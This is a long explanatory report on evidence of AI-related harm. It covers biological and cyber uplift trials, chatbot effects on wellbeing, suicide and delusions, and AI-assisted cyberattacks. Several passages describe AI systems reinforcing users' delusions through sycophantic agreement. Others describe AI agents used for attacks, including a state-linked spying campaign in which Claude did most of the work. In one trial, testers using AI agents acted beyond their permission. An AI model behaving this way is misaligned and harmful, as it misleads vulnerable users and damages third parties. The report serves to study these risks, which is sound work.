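The assignment was only partly random. The study randomly assigned 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds to work with or without AI, and most of them did a single coding task. Ten people from other fields answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI on a fixed schedule. Comparing each of the ten with themselves removes the effect of differences in ability, but ten people are a narrow sample of novices.

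AI gave no measurable benefit in one of the eight sets, a long virology design problem. Participants with AI scored 0.534 and those without scored 0.582, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups had received the scientific paper that contained most of what they needed, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the AI's main advantage, which was finding the right information. Some models also refused to help, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

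### Trials with PhD scientists

AI companies run their own trials with trained scientists and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. These trials use more recent models than the Boston trial did, but they are much smaller, and the outcome measured is usually a written plan.

To test Claude Mythos Preview, its April 2026 model, Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible errors, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. The 12 people who used the model averaged 4.3 such errors, significantly fewer than the six who had only the internet. No one wrote a complete protocol, and the best one had two such errors.

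The other groups in the same comparison show how noisy such small trials are. People who used Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 fatal errors, while those who used its successor, Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. The newer model was probably no worse at biology. The difference could be due to chance, or to the extra day the Opus 4.5 group had to spread out its 16 hours.

Anthropic ran a similar test in chemistry for Claude Mythos 5, released in June. Seven chemists using the model produced significantly better work than three using only the internet. In a separate exercise, five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user, planned an attack on paper, and every plan had critical gaps.

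In a defensive exercise, pairs of a biologist and an AI specialist used AI to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Surprisingly, two of the three pairs with a general microbiologist outscored all three pairs with a plant disease specialist. The pairs took 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. When Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with Mythos 5.1, the pairs with a plant disease specialist did slightly better, although the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. No pair in either exercise worked without AI, so the time saved is an estimate, not a measured effect.

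In both June and September, the testers found that the models made optimistic plans and stated guesses as confidently as facts. With Mythos 5.1, users who knew enough to challenge a wrong answer tended to catch it, while others kept using it. Anthropic says it can't be fully sure whether the model could significantly help someone with only basic technical training make a known weapon, and applies its protections as if it could.

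### Why the laboratory and computer results differ

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the Boston trial and Zhang's, because an increase of three and a half times is above 2.62, the upper limit of Hong's pooled interval.

The usual explanation is that a chatbot can tell someone what to do but can't give them tacit knowledge, such as manual skill. This fits some of the Boston results better than others. It fits the popularity of YouTube, where people can watch a technique, but it fits the results for individual tasks less well. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, which the researchers had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. It seemed not to help at all with finishing the assembly of DNA, partly because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

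The trials also measured different outcomes. Zhang's participants earned credit for each right answer, while those in Boston had to succeed at three tasks in a row. Someone with a 50 per cent chance at each task completes all three about one time in eight. AI can therefore help a little at every stage without enabling many more people to finish, and if it fails at one stage, that can cancel the gains at the others.

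Novices also don't use AI models as well as they could. In Zhang's study, the models often scored higher alone than the novices using them. In the Boston study, people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. A novice may not know what to ask, or may reject a right answer and trust a wrong one. If this lack of skill is the main limit, uplift could grow with practice, even if models don't improve.

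### Novices or experts

One objection to the Boston trial is that it tested novices. People who already know some biology can ask better questions and notice bad answers, so new capabilities should help them first. By the time novices succeed in a trial, people with partial training may have been benefiting for a year or more. Neither the head of Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme nor the suspected sender of the 2001 anthrax letters was a novice.

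Novices far outnumber trained biologists. Suppose one person in a million would attempt a mass killing, whatever their education. A country of 60 million would then have 60 such people, while its 40,000 trained biologists would include 0.04 on average. The biologists would be the greater danger only if a biologist who tried were over 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice. That is possible if a novice's chance is practically zero, because 1,500 times that chance could still be small. AI could therefore raise the total risk a great deal by giving novices a real chance, or by helping the few people who lack only one or two skills.

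Current evidence doesn't settle whether novices or experts gain more from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that uplift may depend on what users already know, and that experts may use AI to work in neighbouring disciplines. The experts who tested Claude Mythos Preview thought it helped most in the areas they knew least about, though one warned that people are worst at spotting errors outside their own field. In the Boston study, prior experience in biology made no detectable difference to how much AI helped, but nearly all the participants had very little experience.

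A trial of experts in a real laboratory would be more informative but harder to run, partly because experts differ so much in skill that two small groups would rarely be comparable. Researchers could avoid this problem by having each expert do one task with AI and a similar task without it, in random order. A co-author of the Boston trial, writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, adds that success is harder to define in original research than in a standard procedure, and that studying dangerous research needs closer oversight.

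### Trials of cyberattack skill

Hacking is a better subject for trials because participants can attack a copy of a real computer system without hurting anyone. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which took place between September 2025 and January 2026. In it, 157 people of varying skill tried three simulated attacks, each with several stages. Half of the participants had access to chatbots from 2025.

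The gains in completing whole attacks were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technically skilled people. Almost no one completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the opening questions, which suggests that AI helped them get started and stay motivated. Half of the AI group also had requests refused.

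These results were out of date within weeks of the trial's end. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, describes giving the same challenges to AI agents available in April 2026. The agents solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave simple instructions that required no hacking knowledge and stepped in only when a process froze. There was no control group, but the main point didn't require one, since people with eight hours and a 2025 chatbot had almost always failed at the harder challenges.

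A trial with a 2026 model also found large gains for experienced people. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 penetration testers, who look for weaknesses in computer systems with the owner's permission. They paired the testers by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair access to an AI agent. Everyone had eight hours to test an identical network.

| | With AI | Without AI |
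|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Average number of weaknesses found | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Testers who found a weakness on the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Testers who went beyond their permission | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The tester with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, although the highest score came from a tester without it. The agent working alone scored 76, more than the average for either group, but never got into the internal network. People who could redirect the agent often got in, so human skill and AI added to each other in this kind of work.

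The last row of the table concerns actions against machines that participants had no permission to test. In a real network, those machines could have belonged to someone else, so such actions could harm third parties even without ill will. People with AI took 505 of these actions, and people without it took eight. Four people with AI accounted for 87 per cent of the 505, but even without those four and their partners, such actions were much more common in the AI group.

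According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), the training company Hack The Box made an earlier and much larger comparison, between 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that did not, in a three-day contest. Experienced teams gained a lot, while less skilled teams did worse. In RAND's trial, by contrast, novices gained more. Hack The Box's evidence is weaker because teams were not randomly assigned to use AI.

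Like AISI's simulated attacks, these exercises had no active defenders. AI may help defenders as well, and a trial that tests only attackers can't measure that. Attacks that criminals have carried out with AI are a different kind of evidence, because they involve real victims and defences.

### How well the 2025 results have aged

The two RAND studies show how quickly a finding of little uplift can become outdated. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of the cyber tasks leading models can reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, that length would have grown about twelvefold between July 2025 and December 2026.

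Laboratory work has probably changed less. An agent can take over a hacking task completely, but in the Boston laboratory a person still had to handle the cells. Better models should make fewer of the errors that held people back when assembling DNA, and they may explain equipment and photographs more clearly, but people will still need to practise. Anthropic's trials with 2026 models support this assessment, since written plans improved but still contained fatal errors. The trials did not test whether anyone could carry out the plans.

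The Boston result is therefore a useful baseline but a poor guide to what a novice could do with AI now. The control group's result should stay relevant longest. Before the trial, experts disagreed widely about how many novices could do this work with the internet alone, and researchers can now compare newer models with a measured figure of 6.6 per cent.

Repeating such trials is possible but slow. According to the METR essay, the Boston trial cost $1.9 million and four people worked on it for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The essay proposes a large trial about every six months, separate from the quick tests before each release. That schedule would work for online services, whose providers can tighten safeguards after a bad result, but the result would come too late for an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

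### Trials of users' wellbeing

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest trials of how chatbot use affects wellbeing. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked.

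The differences between the randomised groups were small and mixed. People assigned to discuss personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The voice versions at first seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users.

The most widely repeated finding was that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. This is only a correlation, because the researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but participants decided how long to talk. Heavy use may make people lonely, lonely people may talk to a chatbot more, or both. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT at all was good or bad for people.

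In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to talk to a companion chatbot or to play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. The chatbot had no significant effect on participants' social lives and relationships. However, ten minutes a day is far less than the use that worries people, and the researchers could not ethically assign anyone to spend hours a day with a chatbot to see whether it harmed them.

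A chatbot designed for therapy can help. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College had trained on therapy conversations written by experts. They recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list.

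After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list, on a scale that runs to 27. Anxiety and concerns about eating also improved more with Therabot. This is good evidence that a carefully built chatbot can relieve symptoms, but the comparison probably overstates the benefit, because people on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment. Staff also monitored the conversations and stepped in when they saw a danger, so the result doesn't apply to a general-purpose chatbot that someone uses alone.

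Advice from a general-purpose model did less good. Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, assigned 2,302 people in Britain to different kinds of conversation with a chatbot. About three-quarters of those who discussed their health, career or relationships later said they had followed its advice. Two to three weeks afterwards, their wellbeing was no better than that of people who had only chatted casually with it. Because so many people follow a chatbot's advice, the quality of that advice matters even when it has no average effect on wellbeing.

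Averages can also hide harm to a few people. If a chatbot slightly improved the mood of 990 people in a thousand and made ten much worse, the average could still show a benefit. The people in the gravest danger are the least likely to be in a trial, because researchers often exclude people who are suicidal or psychotic to keep them safe.

### Persuasion and suicide

There is direct evidence that conversation with an AI can change what people do. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), a study from AISI and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and had almost three times the effect of professional canvassers on real donations. A donation is better evidence than a questionnaire answer because the person gives up money.

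This makes it harder to argue that a chatbot only provides information and that its influence on users can be ignored. It doesn't show that a chatbot can talk someone into or out of suicide. Giving to charity is a small act that many people already approve of, whereas suicide goes against most people's strongest wishes and may depend on illness, alcohol, a recent loss and whether a lethal means is at hand. The AI in a persuasion trial is also trying to bring about a particular result, while a chatbot that harms someone in crisis may have no such aim and may just agree with them too readily.

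A trial to see whether a chatbot causes deaths would be unethical, and a trial of a chatbot meant to prevent suicide would have to be very large. If ten in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, researchers would need to follow about 3.5 million people in each group for a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-fifth fall in suicides. Trials can measure suicidal thoughts, or whether people contact a helpline, with far fewer participants. To study deaths, researchers have to rely on records of what users say and on individual cases.

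## How common risk is among users

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that more than a million people a week have conversations with ChatGPT that contain signs of suicidal planning or intent. A population as large as ChatGPT's users would probably include about that many people in crisis anyway, so the count does not show that the chatbot harmed them. Patient records and collected accounts are better evidence of harm, especially for people prone to delusions, but they cannot show how often it happens.

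### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of three problems: possible suicidal planning or intent, psychosis or mania, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. Psychosis is a loss of touch with reality, and mania is a state of extreme energy and often grandiose ideas. OpenAI describes emotional reliance as attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

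ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. Multiplying that number by OpenAI's percentages, as the Australian Psychological Society did for the first two rows, gives the number of people:

| Sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
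| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several signs, so the rows overlap and can't be added to get a total. By 2026 ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users. If the percentages stayed the same, the number in the first row would rise to 1.35 million people, even with no change in how the chatbot affects people.

A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly total would be 1.2 million if the same people appeared every week, and over 60 million if different people appeared each week. The true number is somewhere between. The total matters because a few people in a long crisis need different help from many people who each have one bad night.

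In October 2026 OpenAI released figures on how long teenagers use ChatGPT, though these do not measure distress. Teenagers average under 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2 per cent use it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The average is reassuring about most teenagers, but 2 per cent of a million would still be 20,000, and long sessions are the kind of use that worries clinicians most.

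### How providers detect a crisis

No provider can have staff read hundreds of millions of conversations, so providers use software to search for signs of risk. The usual tool is a classifier, which Anthropic describes as a small AI model that scans conversations as they happen. Before searching users' conversations, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what a worrying conversation looks like and had outside clinicians review its definitions.

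Anthropic uses a classifier on Claude to decide when to show a banner offering crisis support. It flags possible suicidal thoughts, but also fiction about suicide. This is sensible for a banner, which a novelist can ignore, but an estimate of how many users are suicidal based on these flags would wrongly include people writing fiction.

When an event is rare, even a very accurate detector can overstate how common it is. If 1,000 of a million users are in a suicidal crisis, a detector that catches 90 per cent of them finds 900. If it also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users, that adds 999 people. The provider would then report that 0.19 per cent of users were in crisis when the true share was 0.10 per cent, and more than half of the people flagged would not be in crisis.

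OpenAI acknowledges this problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease. It accepts some false positives in order to catch a useful share of the real cases, and it warns that small differences in method can change the results considerably. It also expects that later figures will not be directly comparable with these. A rise from 0.15 to 0.20 per cent could therefore mean that more people are in crisis, that people are more willing to tell a chatbot about it, or that the detector has become more sensitive.

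Detectors also miss some people at risk. OpenAI has said its classifier for blocking harmful content sometimes underestimates how serious a conversation is. A person can plan a suicide without mentioning it, or mention it so indirectly that neither software nor a friend would notice. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that testers had explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent, and that no alert reached the parent. The system may have failed to detect the danger or failed to send the alert.

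Errors could make OpenAI's estimate too high or too low. Outsiders can't check it without access to private conversations, and OpenAI has an interest in how the public sees the result. Still, publishing a figure above a million brought the company bad press, which makes it less likely that OpenAI chose its definitions only to look good.

### Comparison with the general population

In the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health, about 5 per cent of adults say they seriously considered suicide in the past year, and about 1.4 per cent say they made a plan. If ChatGPT's 800 million users resembled American adults, about 40 million would seriously consider suicide in a year, and about 11 million would make a plan.

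These are yearly figures, while OpenAI's are weekly, so the comparison depends on how long a crisis lasts. If each person who makes a plan is in danger for one week, about 215,000 would be in danger in any given week. If the danger lasts six weeks, the number rises to about 1.3 million, slightly more than OpenAI's count. Including people who consider suicide without making a plan would raise either figure, and excluding people who never mention it to a chatbot would lower it.

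ChatGPT's users also live all over the world, and many are young adults, who report suicidal thoughts more often than older people do. The comparison is therefore too rough to show whether users are more or less suicidal than other people. It shows only that a total of about a million is plausible even if ChatGPT makes nobody worse.

The figure for psychosis and mania does not clearly show an excess either. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, one of several illnesses that cause psychosis. At that rate, about 2.7 million of 800 million people would have schizophrenia, nearly five times OpenAI's weekly count. But most of them would not show acute symptoms in a given week, and some may be too ill to use a chatbot.

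But the comparison doesn't show that ChatGPT does no harm either. The number of users who show suicidal intent would be 1.2 million a week whether ChatGPT made matters worse for 1% of them (12,000 people) or helped 10% (120,000).

### How many people turn to chatbots for support

Surveys find that emotional use of chatbots is common, but the results vary with the question. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reports that 12 per cent of Americans aged 13 to 17 surveyed in autumn 2025 had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and 16 per cent for casual conversation. Common Sense Media found that about one in three teenagers used chatbots for social interaction and relationships, a much broader category.

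Estimates of how many adults use chatbots for mental health range from roughly 25 to 50 per cent, according to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of patients seeking psychotherapy at a German university clinic. That range combines surveys of the general population in Germany and Britain with American surveys of people who already used chatbots. In February 2025, Sentio University surveyed a still narrower group, 499 American adults who had a continuing mental health condition and had used a chatbot. eMarketer's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* reports that 49 per cent of chatbot users who reported a condition turned to chatbots for mental health support. Ninety per cent gave easy access as a reason, and 70 per cent gave the low price.

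OpenAI's own research found that people used ChatGPT as a therapist or friend in only about 2 per cent of messages, Gizmodo reports. This does not necessarily contradict these surveys, because OpenAI's figure counts messages rather than people. If every user sent 98 messages about work, recipes and homework and two about a painful break-up, only 2 per cent of messages would be emotional, although every user had sought support.

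Most people who ask chatbots for help with personal problems seem to like the help they get. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (McBain et al., 2025) surveyed about 1,000 people aged 12 to 21. Roughly 13 per cent had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and about 93 per cent of those found the advice at least somewhat helpful. Anthropic, using software that analyses conversations without showing them to staff, also found that users' messages to Claude usually became more positive during conversations about personal problems.

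But satisfaction is weak evidence of benefit. A chatbot that agrees with everything may please someone while deepening their problem. A user with a grandiose delusion might write cheerful messages, and people who become seriously ill or die don't answer surveys. In the British trial described earlier, most people followed a chatbot's personal advice, yet their wellbeing was no better a few weeks later.

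Fewer surveys cover suicidal thoughts specifically. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, cite research finding that people's willingness to turn to a chatbot if they had such thoughts had little to do with their willingness to turn to another person. So a chatbot's users in a crisis probably include some who have other help and some who would otherwise have told nobody. The risks and benefits of the conversation are likely to be greatest for the second group.

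### "AI psychosis" and patients' records

In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. Talking to a chatbot feels like talking to a person, but the user knows it is a machine and does not understand how it works, which leaves room for suspicion. In mid-2025 news outlets began to call such cases "AI psychosis".

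*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, applies the term to reports of psychotic symptoms, particularly delusions, that began or got worse while someone was using a chatbot. The term is not a diagnosis. Several psychiatrists object to the word "psychosis" because the reports are mostly about delusions, while psychosis can also involve hallucinations and disordered thinking. The term also implies that chatbots cause the symptoms, which nobody has established.

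The proposed mechanism is a loop in which a user mentions an odd idea, the chatbot agrees and adds detail, and the user returns with a stronger version of it. Over time the chatbot may help build the delusion rather than merely fail to correct it. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that this danger develops over days or weeks and seldom has a single tipping point. If so, checking messages one at a time could miss it, because each reply might look harmless.

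According to Futurism, Østergaard's group then looked for such cases by searching the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one Danish region for "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", and found 181 notes that mentioned them. They judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. Worsened delusions were the most common problem, and Aarhus University's *New research* also mentions possible worsening of mania, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders.

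The Danish researchers counted 38 patients out of 54,000 (0.07 per cent) whom a chatbot might have made worse. This matches OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania only by coincidence, because OpenAI counted users with possible symptoms in a single week, whatever had caused them.

The Danish figure probably undercounts patients whose illness involved a chatbot, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and relied on patients to mention them. Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg". But as PsyPost points out, the notes don't prove that the chatbot caused the symptoms, and some of these patients might have got worse without one. Mania itself may lead a person to sleep less, talk more and spend all night with a chatbot. The study is good evidence that clinicians see this pattern in patients, but it doesn't establish how common the pattern is among users.

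Case reports give more detail about individuals. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, from 2026, describes a patient whose chatbot supported their delusions. Drugs had set off the illness, so the clinicians did not consider the chatbot the main cause, but they thought it had affected the patient's behaviour and engagement with treatment. They suggest that doctors ask which chatbots a patient uses and how often, and consider agreeing limits on use during an acute episode. In another case, from the University of California, San Francisco, a woman with no history of psychosis came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. A psychiatrist at the same university reported treating 12 patients in 2025 whose psychosis-like symptoms were linked to long chatbot use.

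Reviews of these reports can make the evidence look larger than it is. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (2026) lists published material as numbered cases, but "Case 21" is an expert commentary and "Case 22" is a review of other research, so counting the entries would overstate the number of patients. The number of published cases will also grow as clinicians learn to ask about chatbots, even if the illness doesn't become more common.

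### The 185 accounts

The largest collection of detailed personal accounts comes from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe a chatbot has harmed them or someone close to them. Between August 2025 and February 2026, it collected reports through a form on its website. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 of these reports, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Two raters with clinical experience read each report, and a third settled disagreements.

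The raters found clear signs of delusions in 102 of the 185 reports. In 50 of those 102, the chatbot had reportedly confirmed the person's beliefs. More than half of the 102 involved grandiose beliefs, such as having a special mission, and about a third involved beliefs about being persecuted. Of all 185 reports, 57 per cent described social isolation, 33 per cent the breakdown of a relationship and 17 per cent the loss of a job. Eleven mentioned suicidal thoughts, four described a death by suicide and five described harm to other people.

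These percentages describe people who chose to report harm. People whom a chatbot had helped, or who had used one for years without trouble, had no reason to fill in the form. It would therefore be wrong to say that half of chatbot users, or even half of users with a mental illness, develop delusions. Dividing 185 by 900 million would also give the wrong rate of harm, because most people who come to harm have probably never heard of the Human Line Project.

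Nobody checked the reports against medical records, and they were often too brief to settle a diagnosis. In 71 per cent of the reports, the paired raters agreed on whether delusions were present. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was only 0.27 for harm to others, so the figure of five is uncertain.

The wording of the form may also have influenced the results. The most common delusional theme, that the AI was conscious, appeared in 47 of the 102 reports. But the form for relatives and friends asked directly whether the person had said that the AI was conscious, alive or a real person. It also asked about isolation, which was far more common in those reports than in users' own accounts. Relatives may notice a withdrawal that the user doesn't, but people are also more likely to report something when asked about it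 directly.

In most of the 86 reports with a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that in April 2025 OpenAI released an overly agreeable version of ChatGPT and gave the chatbot a memory of past conversations. The timing suggests these changes may have contributed, but the form opened that August, when newspapers were running many such stories, and people tend to report recent events.

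Two of the researchers have received OpenAI funding for other work, and the head of the Human Line Project is a co-author, so the study has links to both sides of the dispute. The researchers describe it as an early search for warning signs. Drug regulators use reports of suspected side effects in the same way, to decide what to investigate. The study is useful for this purpose because it identifies delusions, agreement from the chatbot and long use as things to examine in a proper comparison.

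Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, found that difficulty controlling one's own use was the most common concern in 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums. Posts about addiction and dependence far outnumbered those about harm to mental health. But one of the forums is r/ChatbotAddiction, whose members already saw their use as an addiction, so the posts are more useful for learning how people describe compulsive use than for estimating how common it is.

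### Measuring the chatbot's behaviour instead

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft suggest avoiding some of these problems by counting chatbot replies that could plausibly contribute to harm. They argue that a provider can't observe psychological harm directly, because it depends on the user's circumstances and may build up over many conversations, but it can observe what its chatbot writes.

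In four of the eight behaviours they chose, the chatbot claims to have consciousness, emotions, a body or a human life story. In the other four, it encourages attachment by suggesting that it needs the user, presents itself as better than human company, promises to agree whatever happens, or helps the user invade someone else's privacy. One such reply may be harmless, but several close together in a long conversation would be a reason to look closer.

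Their best detector screens every reply with a statistical model that needs little computing power, then uses a large language model to check only the suspicious ones. On replies that a person had labelled, about 86 per cent of the detector's flags were correct, and it caught about 76 per cent of the behaviours, averaged over the eight types. On a large set of real conversations, screening reduced the number of checks by the large language model by 97 per cent, making it practical for a provider to run the detector continuously. In conversations linked to delusions, the flagged replies tended to occur close together, which is consistent with the researchers' idea of gradual risk.

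The method doesn't require guessing a user's state of mind, and it measures something the provider can change. But nobody knows how much each behaviour raises the chance of harm, so users might be no safer if a chatbot stopped claiming to have feelings. The list also leaves out much of what people complain about. In the 185 accounts, the chatbot often confirmed a false belief, but the detector flags a promise of unconditional agreement, which is much rarer. A chatbot that misses a hint that a user is suicidal may also show none of the eight behaviours.

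One person labelled the examples used to check the detector. It was weakest at recognising claims of emotion. Its training examples came from prompts written to provoke the behaviours, so they can't measure how common those behaviours are in ordinary use. The approach would be most valuable if a provider combined it with follow-up surveys of consenting users to learn which behaviours precede a decline.

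### Suicide rates since chatbots spread

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted about 49,500 suicides that year, about 49,300 in 2023, and somewhat fewer in 2024. The share of American high school students who had seriously considered suicide in the past year fell from 22 per cent in 2021 to 20 per cent in 2023. But in England and Wales, registered suicides rose from 5,642 in 2022 to 6,069 in 2023.

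Chatbots spread in both places, so they alone can't explain why the numbers moved in opposite directions. The figures for England and Wales also go by the date a death was registered, usually after an inquest that can take many months, so some people in the 2023 total died before ChatGPT was released.

American suicides have not surged, so chatbots are unlikely to have caused a very large rise in suicide there, unless something else prevented a similar number of deaths. A smaller effect is still possible, because ordinary yearly variation would hide it. American suicides rose by about 2,200 between 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Chatbots could also cause some deaths and prevent a similar number of others, which would leave the total level.

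The effect of chatbots on suicide is harder to study than the effect of the earlier restrictions on gas, pesticides and medicines. Chatbots reached most countries at about the same time, their use grew gradually, and their influence would not show up in any single method of suicide. Suicides among teenagers might be more informative than the national total, since teenagers took up chatbots early, but the smaller count varies more by chance.

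Changes to the chatbots themselves could provide a better test. OpenAI withdrew the overly agreeable version of ChatGPT soon after releasing it, so researchers could check whether psychiatric emergencies rose among its users while it was available and fell afterwards, compared with users of other chatbots. They would need users' consent to link their health records to usage data. A few weeks might be too short to detect a rise in suicides, but hospital visits for psychosis, mania or self-harm are far more common, so a rise in those would be easier to detect.

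## Crime and abuse carried out with AI

Victims of hacking, fraud and faked sexual images often tell the police, a regulator or a hotline, so harm to third parties leaves more public records than a private crisis does. In autumn 2026, British and American agencies reported a wave of hacking by people using AI agents. AI is also involved in fraud complaints worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year and in huge numbers of faked sexual images. No government or AI company has publicly confirmed a biological or chemical attack that depended on AI. However, few of the organisations that keep these records set out to measure AI's part in a crime, and one of the most alarming totals consisted mostly of something else.

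### Cyberattacks

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were using AI agents with software that security professionals had written to test defences. They ran it on cheap open models or on closed models reached through illegal resellers. The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little, but they got in through familiar weaknesses and were noisy enough to detect easily. The NCSC thought that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

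The agency gave no count, so the size of the "marked" rise is unclear. Three weeks earlier its chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks in the coming months. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had by then seen a surge in the discovery of software flaws but no matching rise in attacks that exploited them. The two statements may be compatible, because Horne was launching the agency's annual review, which includes NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) and covers the year to 31 August, just before the rise began.

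Japan has the best data. Companies there must report a breach of personal data to a government commission within three to five days of discovering it. According to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), the commission received 303 reports of unauthorised access in September, about 10 a day, and 830 in the first 16 days of October, about 52 a day. It received 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year.

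The commission's count, though, doesn't show which tools were used in the breaches. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports only a general belief that AI was behind many of them. It also points out that one attack on a cloud provider can affect many companies, each of which may file its own report, so 830 reports could come from far fewer attacks. The widely quoted total of 260 million people, twice Japan's population, counts people once for each breach that affected them. On the other hand, the data exclude banks, telecoms companies and undetected breaches.

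The British rise began a month after the release of GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that could build complete attacks by itself. The model may have contributed to the rise, but monthly reports in Japan had already started increasing in July, and according to Martin, the NCSC blamed cheap open models in general in its warning.

On 5 December the FBI issued its own warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). "Super intelligence" here means AI. Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that an executive order told agencies to use the new term. The FBI wrote that attackers had used AI against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. It named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests. The US cybersecurity agency CISA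 had mentioned "numerous" such attacks earlier that week, also without a figure.

The FBI recognises the use of AI in an intrusion partly by how quickly the intruder acts and adapts, and partly by traces that particular software leaves. The bureau acknowledges that attackers can remove or fake these traces. A count based on these signs would therefore miss careful attackers, and it might include attacks carried out with ordinary automated scripts.

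AI companies have better evidence because they can read the conversations. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. That November it described a spying campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed to a group working for the Chinese state. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and some of the passwords Claude reported finding did not work. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it had shut down more than 40 networks of abusive users since February 2024. It found that they mostly added AI to their existing methods.

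An AI provider can establish that an attacker used AI, which the police often can't. But it sees only what happens on its own service, not what people do with downloaded models, and it decides which cases to publish. If attackers move to open models, the number of cases in providers' reports could fall while attacks increase.

### Fraud and impersonation

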